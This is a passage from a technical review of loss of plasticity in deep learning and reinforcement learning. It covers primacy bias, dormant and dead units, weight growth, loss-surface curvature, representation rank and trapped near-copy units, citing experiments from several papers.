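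A broader comparison by a different group, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to both sides. It tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks. Overestimated values correlated with poor performance more strongly than any other factor on both benchmarks, but on the dog tasks large gradients were a better predictor. At high replay ratios, resets were the most reliable remedy. Resets also reduced overestimation, often more than methods designed to do so. A reset's success is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent had overfitted, had overestimated its values or had lost plasticity in some other way.

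### Data augmentation after priming

*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that data augmentation largely prevented the damage from heavy priming in agents that learn from images. Without augmentation, agents primed with 100,000 updates on 2,000 steps of experience learned much more slowly afterwards. Augmentation also helped agents recover when it was introduced only after priming, so the damage can be reversible even without resetting any weights.

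In ordinary training, though, agents that had trained for a long time without augmentation did not recover when Ma and colleagues switched it on. The reason is unclear. The agents might have collected too much poor data, but another experiment suggests that the value network was the main problem. After a million steps without augmentation, Ma and colleagues turned it on and also added fresh trainable weights to one of the agent's networks, without changing that network's current outputs. Performance improved significantly when they added the weights to the value network. So at least some agents that did not recover with augmentation alone could still learn from their data.

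Agents that used augmentation from the start could stop later without harm, which suggests that the early stage matters most. Ma and colleagues therefore started with one update every two steps and switched to two updates per step once the share of active units in the value network had leveled off. On the four-legged running task, average reward after 2 million steps was 784, compared with 579 at the lower rate throughout and 417 at the higher rate throughout, so the higher rate was harmful at the start but useful later. The gains over the lower rate were much smaller on the two other tasks in the comparison, with average rewards of 880 against 828 and 758 against 710.

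### Noisy environments

If agents rely too heavily on early data, random noise should make the problem worse. Noise that averages to zero cancels out over many samples, but only if the agent gives those samples similar weight. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore expected methods that preserve plasticity to help more as noise increased. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (2026), they trained SAC on three simulated-robot tasks and added noise to either the agent's observations or its actions.

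As predicted, the average advantage of resets across the three tasks grew as observations became noisier. With noisy actions, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp did not directly check whether the agents gave early samples too much weight, so the results fit this explanation but do not confirm it.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured plasticity during training by adding random offsets to the value network's own outputs and recording how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of updates. The loss of plasticity was greatest early in training. On the four-legged running task, most agents that did no better than chance had lost almost all their plasticity, and more noise made this outcome more common. But on the easiest task, a two-legged walker, noise left networks more plastic on average. They suggest that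 the noise kept the agents from settling too early on simple behavior.

Unstable value learning was the main problem for the four-legged robot in the hardest setting, which had the most observation noise. Standard SAC's value estimates diverged and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping value learning stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. This only partly supports Hussing and colleagues' explanation, because a walking humanoid with the same level of noise also lost plasticity, but without comparable overestimation.

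### Agents trained only on fresh data

*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) describes primacy bias as overfitting to earlier experience while the dataset keeps growing. That cannot happen in PPO, which does not keep old experience. PPO agents still lose plasticity, so plasticity loss does not require a buffer of old data.

Juliani and Ash distinguish the decline in their maze agents from overfitting, which improves performance on the training data at the expense of unseen data. Their agents got worse on the mazes they were training on. Giving the network a new final layer did not help, but restarting with entirely random weights did, which suggests that the damage extended to the earlier layers.

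For agents with continuous actions, Grieco and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the shrinking spread of PPO's actions, $\sigma$. They predicted that gradients and curvature grow as $\sigma$ shrinks, and tested this by training a simulated robot arm and resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 rounds of training. Gradients and curvature both changed with $\sigma$ roughly as predicted.

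They then returned to the ant with changing friction. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ prevented PPO's collapse, but its reward leveled off slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000. This suggests that smaller updates kept learning stable but did not restore the agent's ability to adapt. When Grieco and colleagues simply made PPO's $\sigma$ follow the same course as in an agent with a penalty on large weights, PPO did about as well as that agent.

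Differences in $\sigma$ can make comparisons between remedies misleading, because sampling from a wider range of actions changes an agent's score. Grieco and colleagues therefore also tested the final policies without random sampling. The agent with the copied $\sigma$ still matched the one with the weight penalty. Agents trained with both the penalty and continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights, scored about 20% lower. Dohare and colleagues, by contrast, had found that this combination worked best.

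Grieco and colleagues also ran a small test of retargeting on the robot arm. After it had learned to reach target positions, they locked its base joint, so it had to reach them another way. With a single reset of $\sigma$, agents adapted within 100 rounds of training and did much better than agents trained without it. The advantage carried over to a real arm, where they tested one trained policy per method on 50 targets. The reset left the weights that set the average action unchanged, so at least some of the difficulty in adapting came from too little exploration. Someone looking only at rewards could have mistaken this difficulty for damage to those weights.

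### Relation to general loss of plasticity

Primacy bias has the same basic symptom as general loss of plasticity. The general loss often builds up over a long series of tasks, while heavy priming can cause the symptom with 100 steps of experience and no change of task. Nikishin and colleagues also point out that a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, so if it learns badly, it can have worse data to learn from later. In most continual-learning experiments, the network has no influence over the data it receives.

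The timing of a loss of plasticity also affects how much it matters. Ma and colleagues describe the early loss as catastrophic because it can stop an agent from ever learning its task. They call the slower decline later in training benign, since an agent with only one task has less left to learn by then. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that will later be given a new objective.

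## Units that stop contributing

When Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow on a cycle of Atari games, most units in its later layers had become inactive by the time it stopped improving. Inactive units are an appealing explanation for loss of plasticity because researchers can count them and there is a simple reason many of them cannot learn. It is harder to establish whether they cause the decline or only accompany it.

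### How a ReLU dies

With a constant $b$, called the bias, added to its weighted inputs, a ReLU unit's sum $z$ and output $h$ are

$$z = w^\top x + b, \qquad h = \max(0, z).$$

On a single example, the gradient of the loss $L$ for one of the unit's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot x_j.$$

The middle factor is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so an example on which the unit outputs zero does not change the unit's weights. This is normal as long as the unit is active on other examples. But if $z$ is negative on every training example, all the gradients are zero and gradient descent does not change the unit's weights at all. Researchers call such a unit dead. As Lyle and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper, it stays frozen unless its inputs shift in a suitable direction, which can happen if the layers below it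 are still learning.

Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied Atari agents whose first layers kept their random initial weights. More units died when their inputs were far from zero relative to how much those inputs varied. In Pong, for example, most of the screen is a bright background that hardly changes, so a unit's $z$ tends to have the same sign on every screen, which leaves the unit either always on or always off.

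Large updates probably also kill units, though Norton's evidence for this is weaker. Adam changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per update, but these changes can add up across a unit's inputs. The layer in question had 3,136 inputs and a learning rate of 0.00025, so if every input were 1, a single update could move $z$ by almost 0.8.

Some of the damage can occur after the objective changes, while the network is adapting. A sudden change can produce large updates that all push in the same direction. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorize random labels for MNIST images and then reshuffled the labels. At first, the updates mainly made the network less confident in its old answers, and they tended to raise or lower a first-layer unit's $z$ for all training images at once. The number of dead units jumped, but some recovered as the network began to fit the new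 labels. In a similar experiment in their 2023 paper, Adam's default settings killed most of the network's ReLU units, because of the same mismatch between running averages that contributed to the ant's collapse.

### Units that are always on, and smooth activations

An update may instead push $z$ up until it is positive on every example. The unit then passes $z$ on unchanged, which makes it a linear function of its inputs. Gradients still reach it, but a network with too many such units can represent fewer functions. Lyle and colleagues call them "zombie" units.

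Smooth activation functions rarely have a slope of exactly zero. The slope of $\tanh(z)$, for example, is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, which is 1 at $z = 0$ and about 0.00018 at $z = 5$. A unit with large inputs therefore learns extremely slowly but is not completely dead. Leaky ReLU is not smooth, but it has a similar advantage because it multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, which leaves a small gradient.

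In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) tested leaky ReLU and GELU, a smooth function common in language models, on the class-incremental CIFAR-100 problem. Networks with either function still lost plasticity, although those with ordinary ReLUs did worst. A smooth unit can also become almost linear if its inputs barely vary.

### The dormancy score

Counting only dead units misses those that are nearly silent. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each unit a score that compares its activity with that of its layer. For unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units,

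$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's output on input $x$ and $D$ is the set of inputs used for the measurement. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$.

Suppose a layer has four units with mean absolute activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. Their average is 1.0, so the scores are the same four numbers. With a threshold of 0.025, only the last unit is dormant. The third unit is much less active than the first two but well above the threshold. If all four activations fell to a tenth of these values, the scores would not change, so the measure cannot detect a uniform drop in activation across a layer.

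In most of their diagnostic experiments, Sokar and colleagues set the threshold to 0, so they counted only units that output zero on every input in the sample.

### Where dormant units appear

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN on the Atari games Demon Attack and Asterix, and the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. It also rose in SAC agents controlling simulated robots.

Sokar and colleagues suspected that moving targets caused units to go dormant, and tested this with an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes through the data. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle.

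Agents still accumulated dormant units when trained on a fixed dataset of recorded experience, where the targets changed but the inputs did not. When the targets were also fixed, at random values, the number of dormant units fell. In these experiments, changing targets mattered more than changing inputs.

As the replay ratio, the number of updates per step of experience, rose from 0.25 to 2, DQN had more dormant units and performed worse. The experiment doesn't separate dormancy's effect on performance from other effects of a high replay ratio, such as diverging value estimates.

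Dormant units also tended to stay dormant. Sokar and colleagues removed them during training and found that the agents performed as well as before.

In the last of these tests, they trained a DQN agent at a replay ratio of 1, which left it with many dormant units. They then trained its network to reproduce the fixed outputs of a better agent. A network with random weights improved continuously, while the trained network got worse. This is the closest of their experiments to retargeting, though the network was learning a better agent's value estimates for a familiar kind of task, not a different goal.

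### Do dormant units cause the decline?

The pruning experiment shows that the agents were not using their dormant units. It doesn't show that losing those units made learning harder, because the remaining ones might have been enough. Another experiment by Sokar and colleagues suggests that a shortage of active units was not the main problem. When they made DQN's layers two and four times as wide, the share of dormant units stayed about the same. The widest network therefore had roughly four times as many active units, but it performed only slightly better.

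The comparison with a fresh network is also hard to interpret because a trained network differs from a fresh one in many ways besides its dormant units, including the size of its weights. Dormant units kept accumulating in the trained network even though its new target was fixed, whereas fixed targets had reduced dormancy in the earlier tests. Something else about the trained network may have been making its units dormant. Giving dormant units new weights improved DQN's scores, which is stronger evidence that dormancy impairs learning, but the new weights could have helped for other reasons.

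Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested whether inactive units correlated consistently with plasticity. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks that required choosing an action to match an image's label. They varied the images, rewards, optimizers and random starting weights, and measured plasticity with their random-target probe. They argued that a real cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction across these settings. The correlation with inactive units was weak, and its sign depended on how the task gave rewards. The size of the weights and two measures of how varied the network's features and weights were failed the same test. Networks also often lost plasticity without saturated units.

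These results show that inactive units do not explain every case of plasticity loss, but they could still contribute to some. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation, including dormant units, worked in all the settings it tested. Dohare and colleagues count dead units as one cause among several, because in their experiments dead units increased as performance fell, and methods that kept units alive reduced the loss of plasticity. This fits with the 2024 finding by Lyle and colleagues that several mechanisms can each reduce plasticity independently.

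Experiments that directly change the number of live units give mixed results. Norton's Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units out of 64 in the first trained layer, but they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained early layers to reach an average score of zero. Subtracting the average screen from every screen raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63. The agents then reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while agents with unaltered screens had not reached it after 50 million.

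In Breakout, the same change kept more units alive but did not clearly improve average scores. Norton also lowered the learning rate of the first trained layer, which left 36 to 46 units alive instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower. A lower learning rate can slow learning by itself, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of keeping units alive either. Most of Norton's comparisons use a single run per setting, and the agents are unusual because their early layers are frozen.

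Robine and colleagues changed units' activity without replacing any weights. To get every unit on for about half of its inputs, they added an adjustable offset to each unit's $z$, raising it if the unit was on too rarely and lowering it if too often. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, networks with these offsets were more accurate than networks retrained from scratch. Rainbow agents improved in Demon Attack, where most units had been on very rarely, but gained little in BattleZone, where units were already more active.

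This is some of the better evidence that unit activity matters. However, the control also raised accuracy by about one percentage point on a version of Continual ImageNet in which networks showed little loss of plasticity even without it, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to plasticity.

### What the dormancy score misses

The dormancy score also does not detect units that are always on. When Robine and colleagues used it to decide which units to reset on Continual ImageNet, almost no silent units remained, but many of the other units were on for 75% to 95% of inputs. Accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they tested.

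*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Sokar and colleagues found similar results with 32 and 1,024 examples, but a larger sample of the same data cannot show how a unit would respond to different data. A unit that is silent on one task may become active when the inputs change, and then it can learn again.

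In more complex networks, a unit's output can be a poor guide to its ability to learn even on the current data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, give three reasons:

- Some networks add the outputs of several branches together before applying the activation function, so the result does not show what each unit in a branch contributed.
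- With other activation functions, an output near zero does not mean that a unit is stuck. A tanh unit learns most easily when its output is near zero and hardly at all when it is near 1, so the dormancy score can get the two cases backwards.
- Normalization rescales outputs across a layer, so their size no longer reflects the behavior of individual units.

### Measuring gradients

Liu and colleagues kept the form of the dormancy score but replaced activations with gradients:

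$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|g_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|g_k(x)|},$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gradient that reaches unit $i$. The unit counts as inactive if $G_i$ is at or below a threshold. Training already computes these gradients, so the measure adds little cost. In a plain ReLU network, a unit that always outputs zero scores zero on both measures. Klein and colleagues describe an earlier measure that had also adapted the dormancy score to gradients.

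The two scores disagreed in BRO-net, a branched network with layer normalization that is used to control simulated robots. On the dog-walking task, the dormancy score missed units with weak gradients and selected many with strong ones. Removing the units identified by the gradient score had little effect on performance, and less than removing those identified by the dormancy score. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,000 units that the gradient score had classed as inactive early in training, and none later rose above the threshold.

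Liu and colleagues then used each score to choose which units to reset. In BRO-net, resets based on gradients improved performance on four tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid, while resets based on activations did poorly. In a plain ReLU network learning CIFAR-100 classes in stages, the two methods worked about equally well. Gradients therefore seem better for choosing units in complex networks, but most of these comparisons used three or four runs per setting. The study tested three types of agent network and no large transformers.

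A unit with a weak gradient may still be able to learn, however. The gradient depends on the current loss, so a new objective could give the same unit a strong gradient. The robot-control agents each learned a single task, so those experiments did not test whether inactive units would stay inactive after a change of objective. The share of inactive units is also an incomplete guide to performance. In agents with tanh units, it kept rising even though gradient-based resets gave better results than activation-based resets.

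The effect of a gradient also depends on the size of the weights it changes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, therefore divided each unit's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, and called a unit stagnant if this ratio was below a quarter of its layer's average. They studied groups of agents that learn to cooperate. In a simple game with two agents, they made selected units stagnant by altering their gradients, without changing what the units computed. The more units they altered, the larger the error in the agents' value estimates. This is a more direct test than pruning, but weakening gradients should slow learning anyway, so it doesn't show how much stagnant units contribute to a decline that arises naturally.

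In the unaltered game, the agents learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first. Their error leveled off at a much higher level than it had the first time. By then the average gradient was close to zero, and the weights had grown large.

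## Growing weights, sharper loss surfaces and less varied representations

The cooperating agents had both weak gradients and large weights. In networks with normalization layers, large weights directly weaken the gradients, as a short calculation shows.

### How large weights slow learning

Suppose that a normalization layer rescales a layer's output to a fixed size. Multiplying all of the layer's weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ then has no effect on what the network computes, so $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

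$$c\,\nabla f(c\theta) = \nabla f(\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta).$$

Weights three times as large therefore receive a gradient one third the size. Each step also matters less, because only the direction of $\theta$ affects the output, and a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. In plain gradient descent the two effects multiply. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, accordingly define the effective learning rate $\tilde\eta$, for a nominal learning rate $\eta$, as

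$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \ \text{ for plain gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \ \text{ for updates of fixed size},$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm, or length, of the weight vector. If the norm triples, each step of plain gradient descent turns the weights one ninth as far. Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so its steps turn the weights about one third as far.

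The same property makes weights grow. The loss does not change along the direction of $\theta$, so the gradient is at right angles to $\theta$. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step of length $u$ raises the squared norm from $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + u^2$. Unless weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or something similar shrinks the weights, the effective learning rate keeps falling.

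Lyle and colleagues tested whether weight growth matters by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and drawing new labels 500 times. With layer normalization, the weights grew, the outputs became much less sensitive to changes in the weights, and performance fell on later tasks. When the researchers repeated the experiment but shrank the weights back to their initial norm after each task, performance stayed at the level of a fresh network. Shrinking the weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so this is strong evidence that weight growth caused the decline.

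The same network without normalization also had growing weights and falling performance, but its outputs became far too sensitive to its weights. Klein and colleagues also describe this pattern, in which gradients grow with the weights and training becomes unstable. We therefore can't tell from a large weight norm alone whether a network's steps have become too small or too large.

Smaller steps can also be useful. When Lyle and colleagues held the effective learning rate constant in Rainbow agents, the agents often did worse on Atari games than agents whose weights could grow. Gradually lowering the learning rate from 0.0000625 to 0.000001 eliminated the difference. Weight growth had been acting as an unplanned learning-rate schedule, and the agents seem to have needed small steps to master some parts of the games. Such a schedule can suit a single task, but it causes problems if the task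 changes after the steps have become tiny.

Raising the learning rate again can then help. Lyle and colleagues studied this in a 2025 paper on grokking, where a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 117, using 20% of the possible pairs. Networks in this setting typically fit those pairs within a thousand updates. The researchers kept the learning rate too low for the network to generalize, in some runs for several hundred thousand updates, and then raised it. A rate of 0.01 made the network generalize, but a rate of 0.001 did not change its internal features enough.

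The task stayed the same throughout, so this experiment doesn't test retargeting. The warm-starting experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing it, because there the higher learning rate helped a classifier use new data. The weights had to stay small for this to work, because in networks whose weights could grow, updates of similar size changed the internal features less in the second stage of training.

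A higher effective learning rate does not always work. In transformers with layer normalization, it led to generalization only when Lyle and colleagues also applied weight decay to the normalization layers' scaling factors. Without that, the inputs to the attention mechanism, which controls how strongly each position in a sequence draws on the others, were so large that training was difficult. Repeatedly raising the learning rate also made some Atari agents unstable at high replay ratios. They did better when the increases stopped after 40 million frames.

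### Sharpness and lost directions of curvature

The shape of the loss surface also affects whether a step reduces the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the surface curves around the current weights. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in one direction, and the largest is the usual measure of sharpness.

Along a single direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss near a minimum is about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance to the minimum. A gradient step changes $x$ to

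$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x,$$

which gets closer to zero only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$. The sharpest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. If the largest curvature is 100, the learning rate must stay below 0.02. In a direction with curvature 0.1, each step then covers less than 0.2% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 350 steps. If the sharpness rises to 1,000, it takes about 3,500. A sharper surface can thus raise the retargeting cost tenfold even if the network can still learn the new objective.

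Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested whether training sharpens the loss surface or whether any movement away from the initial weights does. They trained one network on a changing objective and moved an identical network in random directions, using steps of the same length. They measured sharpness in both with the Hessian of a loss for shifting the network's outputs by random amounts. Sharpness rose in both networks, but much faster in the trained one. Only the trained network developed conflicts between examples, where reducing the error on one input increases it on another.

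They also found that the loss on the random-target probe fell more slowly and more erratically the longer the network had trained on its main task. It did not improve at first and then level off early, as it would have if the network were stuck in a poor minimum. In this case, loss of plasticity meant that the network needed more updates to learn new targets, not that there was a fixed limit on what it could learn.

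Sharpness measures curvature only in the most curved direction. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues argue that the number of curved directions matters more. At the start of each new task, they estimated how many of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, by absolute value, make up 99% of the total. On four common benchmarks, including Continual ImageNet, this number fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly constant when they did not. Wider and deeper networks still lost plasticity, but later.

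The full Hessian is too large to compute for most networks, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimated its rank from the gradients of individual examples. When they checked the estimate in a small network, it was accurate for the first few tasks and somewhat less accurate later, though it still followed the overall trend. They do not know why networks lose directions of curvature, and the fact that this loss coincides with the loss of plasticity does not show that one causes the other.

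A simplified model explains why a shortage of curved directions would slow learning. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, analyze a ReLU network in which only the first layer learns and each unit stays on or off for the same inputs as at the start. The network's errors on its training examples then depend on a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel, with entries

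$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

Each entry of $K$ measures how much a step that changes the output on example $j$ also changes the output on example $i$. With squared error, the part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^k$ over $k$ updates.

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, less than 1% of that part remains after 500 updates. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, 95% remains, and it takes about 50,000 updates to get below 1%. In this model, a network learns a task within its budget of updates only if most of its error lies along eigenvectors with large enough eigenvalues. Consistent with this, Prakash and colleagues found that in networks trained on Continual ImageNet, the Hessian had many clearly positive eigenvalues at task 50, but by task 300 all but a few isolated eigenvalues were close to zero.

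Too much curvature in one direction and too little in most others can be the same problem, an uneven spread of the kernel's eigenvalues. According to *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), a network's ability to learn an unknown future task depends on this unevenness rather than on the eigenvalues' overall size. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and progress stalls in the directions with the smallest ones. Training should not aim for a perfectly even kernel, however, because learning a task means becoming more responsive in the directions that task needs.

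### Less varied representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of outputs from one of its hidden layers, usually the last. If the lists for different inputs vary in only a few ways, the output layer has little to work with. Researchers measure this by putting the lists for many inputs into a matrix, one row per input, and computing its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which show how strongly the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. One common definition of stable rank is

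$$\text{stable rank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i} > 0.99\right\},$$

the number of directions needed to account for more than 99% of the total. Lewandowski and colleagues applied the same formula to the Hessian, under the name effective rank. Other papers use both names for different formulas, so their figures are often not comparable.

A layer with four units might have singular values of 10, 8, 6 and 4. The first three make up only 86% of the total, so the stable rank is 4. After long training, the values might be 50, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first now makes up 99.2% of the total, so the stable rank is 1. The layer still varies in the other three directions, but so little that the output layer would need very large weights to use them. The network will be slow to learn a new task that depends on those directions unless the earlier layers change.

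Large targets can produce this kind of collapse. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues trained networks to fit random numbers with a constant added, then to fit new random numbers. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new targets. A single direction in the networks' representations had come to encode the constant, and it was far larger than everything else in them. Layer normalization reduced the problem but did not remove it.

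The targets in the first stage never changed, so networks can lose plasticity without non-stationarity. The result is also relevant to agents that estimate value, because their targets drift away from zero as they improve.

But the rank of a representation does not by itself determine whether a network can keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images and periodically shuffled the labels. With tanh units, the rank fell but the networks kept learning. With leaky ReLU units, the networks lost plasticity even with a penalty that kept the rank high. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, rank and error both rose.

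### Several causes at once

The same experiment also counts against the idea that networks stop learning because their updates shrink. In the leaky ReLU networks, updates got larger while learning got worse. Linear networks did not lose plasticity on this problem, which is partly why Lewandowski and colleagues looked to curvature for an explanation.

Lyle and colleagues had already used their comparison of 128 agents to reject both weight size and representation rank as the cause. Agents with larger weights lost more plasticity when they learned from CIFAR-10 images, but slightly less when they learned from MNIST digits. Whether rank correlated positively or negatively with plasticity loss depended on the rewards.

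Requiring a consistent correlation is too strict if several causes interact, as Lyle and colleagues' own later work shows. In their 2024 paper on separating the causes, weights grew in every type of network that lost plasticity. But in networks without normalization, growth leveled off once the units saturated, because saturated units pass back no gradient to make the weights grow further. A network with badly saturated units can therefore have smaller weights than a healthier one. So weight growth can cause harm even though the size of the weights is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

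Because several mechanisms can each reduce plasticity, Lyle and colleagues argue for a "Swiss cheese model," which combines remedies so that one may stop a problem another misses. In all the classification problems they tested, combining weight decay with layer normalization, which keeps units out of ranges where they respond poorly, prevented loss of plasticity. In Atari agents, however, weight decay interfered with learning.

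Different causes can lead to a similar end state. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on large targets, a ReLU network with many dead units and a leaky ReLU network trained on changing labels. In all three, the neural tangent kernel had become less varied than in a fresh network, so an update for one input also changed the outputs for many others. Prakash and colleagues treat the separate explanations as aspects of one phenomenon, the collapse of curvature. Their main evidence is that remedies designed for different problems all prevented the collapse. This is suggestive, but the same result would appear if healthy curvature were just a sign that a network is still learning well.

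### Why gradient descent does not escape

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a new task can fail to push a damaged network back into a better state. It proves that gradient descent cannot leave certain regions of parameter space. In one, the network has frozen units, whose slope is zero on every input, as in a dead ReLU. In another, it has cloned units. In the simplest case, two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. They compute the same output and receive the same error signal, so they get the same update and remain identical whatever the task. The result also holds for Adam if its running averages start out identical for the two units.

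Joudaki and colleagues tested this by widening trained networks with exact copies of their units. Plain gradient descent and Adam never separated the copies. In simple networks, a single update with random noise 1% as large as the gradient began to separate them. Vision transformers also left the trap after a small disturbance, but did not move far from it. Such traps may therefore be easy to leave with a little randomness, and real training would rarely produce exact copies.

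Near-copies are more realistic, and *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can also trap a network. The network has two ReLU units without biases, two-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a disk, and weight decay of strength $\lambda$. The first task pushes both units toward the same direction, and the second requires them to separate. During the first task, the angle $\delta$ between the units shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $T$ is training time, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

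The two units respond differently only to inputs that turn one on and leave the other off, which are a fraction $\delta/\pi$ of all inputs. Those inputs push the units apart, while all the others give both units the same kind of update and, on average, shrink the gap between them. The exact gradient averages over all possible inputs, so it always includes the rare ones, and their effect is large enough to move the units apart overall. If the network trains on small random batches, it may not encounter any of these inputs before the angle has shrunk further and made them even rarer.

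Zhao and colleagues prove that if training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, the recovery time grows in proportion to $T$ and is about $0.085\,T$ for $\lambda = 0.05$. If training instead uses batches of $b$ examples and a small learning rate $\eta$, the network very probably stays stuck for a time that grows exponentially with $1/\eta$, provided the first task lasts longer than roughly $\log(b/\eta)$. A network that starts the second task from its initial weights learns it quickly. The proof covers only certain initial weights, which random initialization produces about 1% of the time.

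In simulations with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16, they trained 64 networks on the first task and then gave each up to 200,000 updates on the second. The number that succeeded was as follows:

| Updates on the first task | Random batches | Exact gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 64 | 64 |
| 200,000 | 59 | 64 |
| 300,000 | 20 | 64 |
| 400,000 | 7 | 64 |

The usual warning signs would not appear in this failure, because each unit stays active on half of the inputs throughout. Training for longer on the second task did not help much, and in a set of longer runs, all the recoveries came fairly early. Larger batches did help, and in one setting, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%. Weight decay protects plasticity in other experiments but contributes to the failure here, because it draws the two units together. In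 a wider network, though, other units might learn the new task, so it is unclear how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

By contrast, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* proves that a network can adapt to an arbitrarily large change of task if the change comes in small enough steps. The proof assumes that the network starts in a region where the loss curves upward in every direction, and that each small change only stretches or rotates the loss surface. Gradient descent can then follow the minimum as it moves. A network that has already lost most of its directions of curvature does not meet the first condition, so the theorem applies to preventing the loss of plasticity but not to reversing it.

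### Predicting the loss in advance

A useful warning sign would show, before training on a new task, that a checkpoint will learn it poorly. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that high rank, in either the representation or the neural tangent kernel, does not guarantee that a network will learn.

In one of their examples, the network's last hidden layer represents 98 of 100 inputs in completely different ways and outputs only zeros for the other two. The output weights are all zero. The rank is 98 out of a possible 100, which looks excellent, but the new task requires nonzero outputs for only those two inputs. Every gradient is therefore zero, and the network makes no progress at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights can learn the same task almost completely in a single step.

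Wang and colleagues built this example as an illustration and do not suggest that ordinary training produces such networks. Only measures that count directions fail on it. A measure of how uneven the kernel's eigenvalues are would flag this checkpoint, because some of them are zero, but it could not show whether a particular new task depends on the missing directions.

An alternative measure, optimization readiness, uses the new task's own examples and labels. It combines the gradient's strength with its consistency across batches. Under standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, it gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update. On shuffled MNIST images and a slowly changing prediction task, it was more reliable than measures that ignore the labels at ranking checkpoints by how much they would improve, even with 1% of the validation data.

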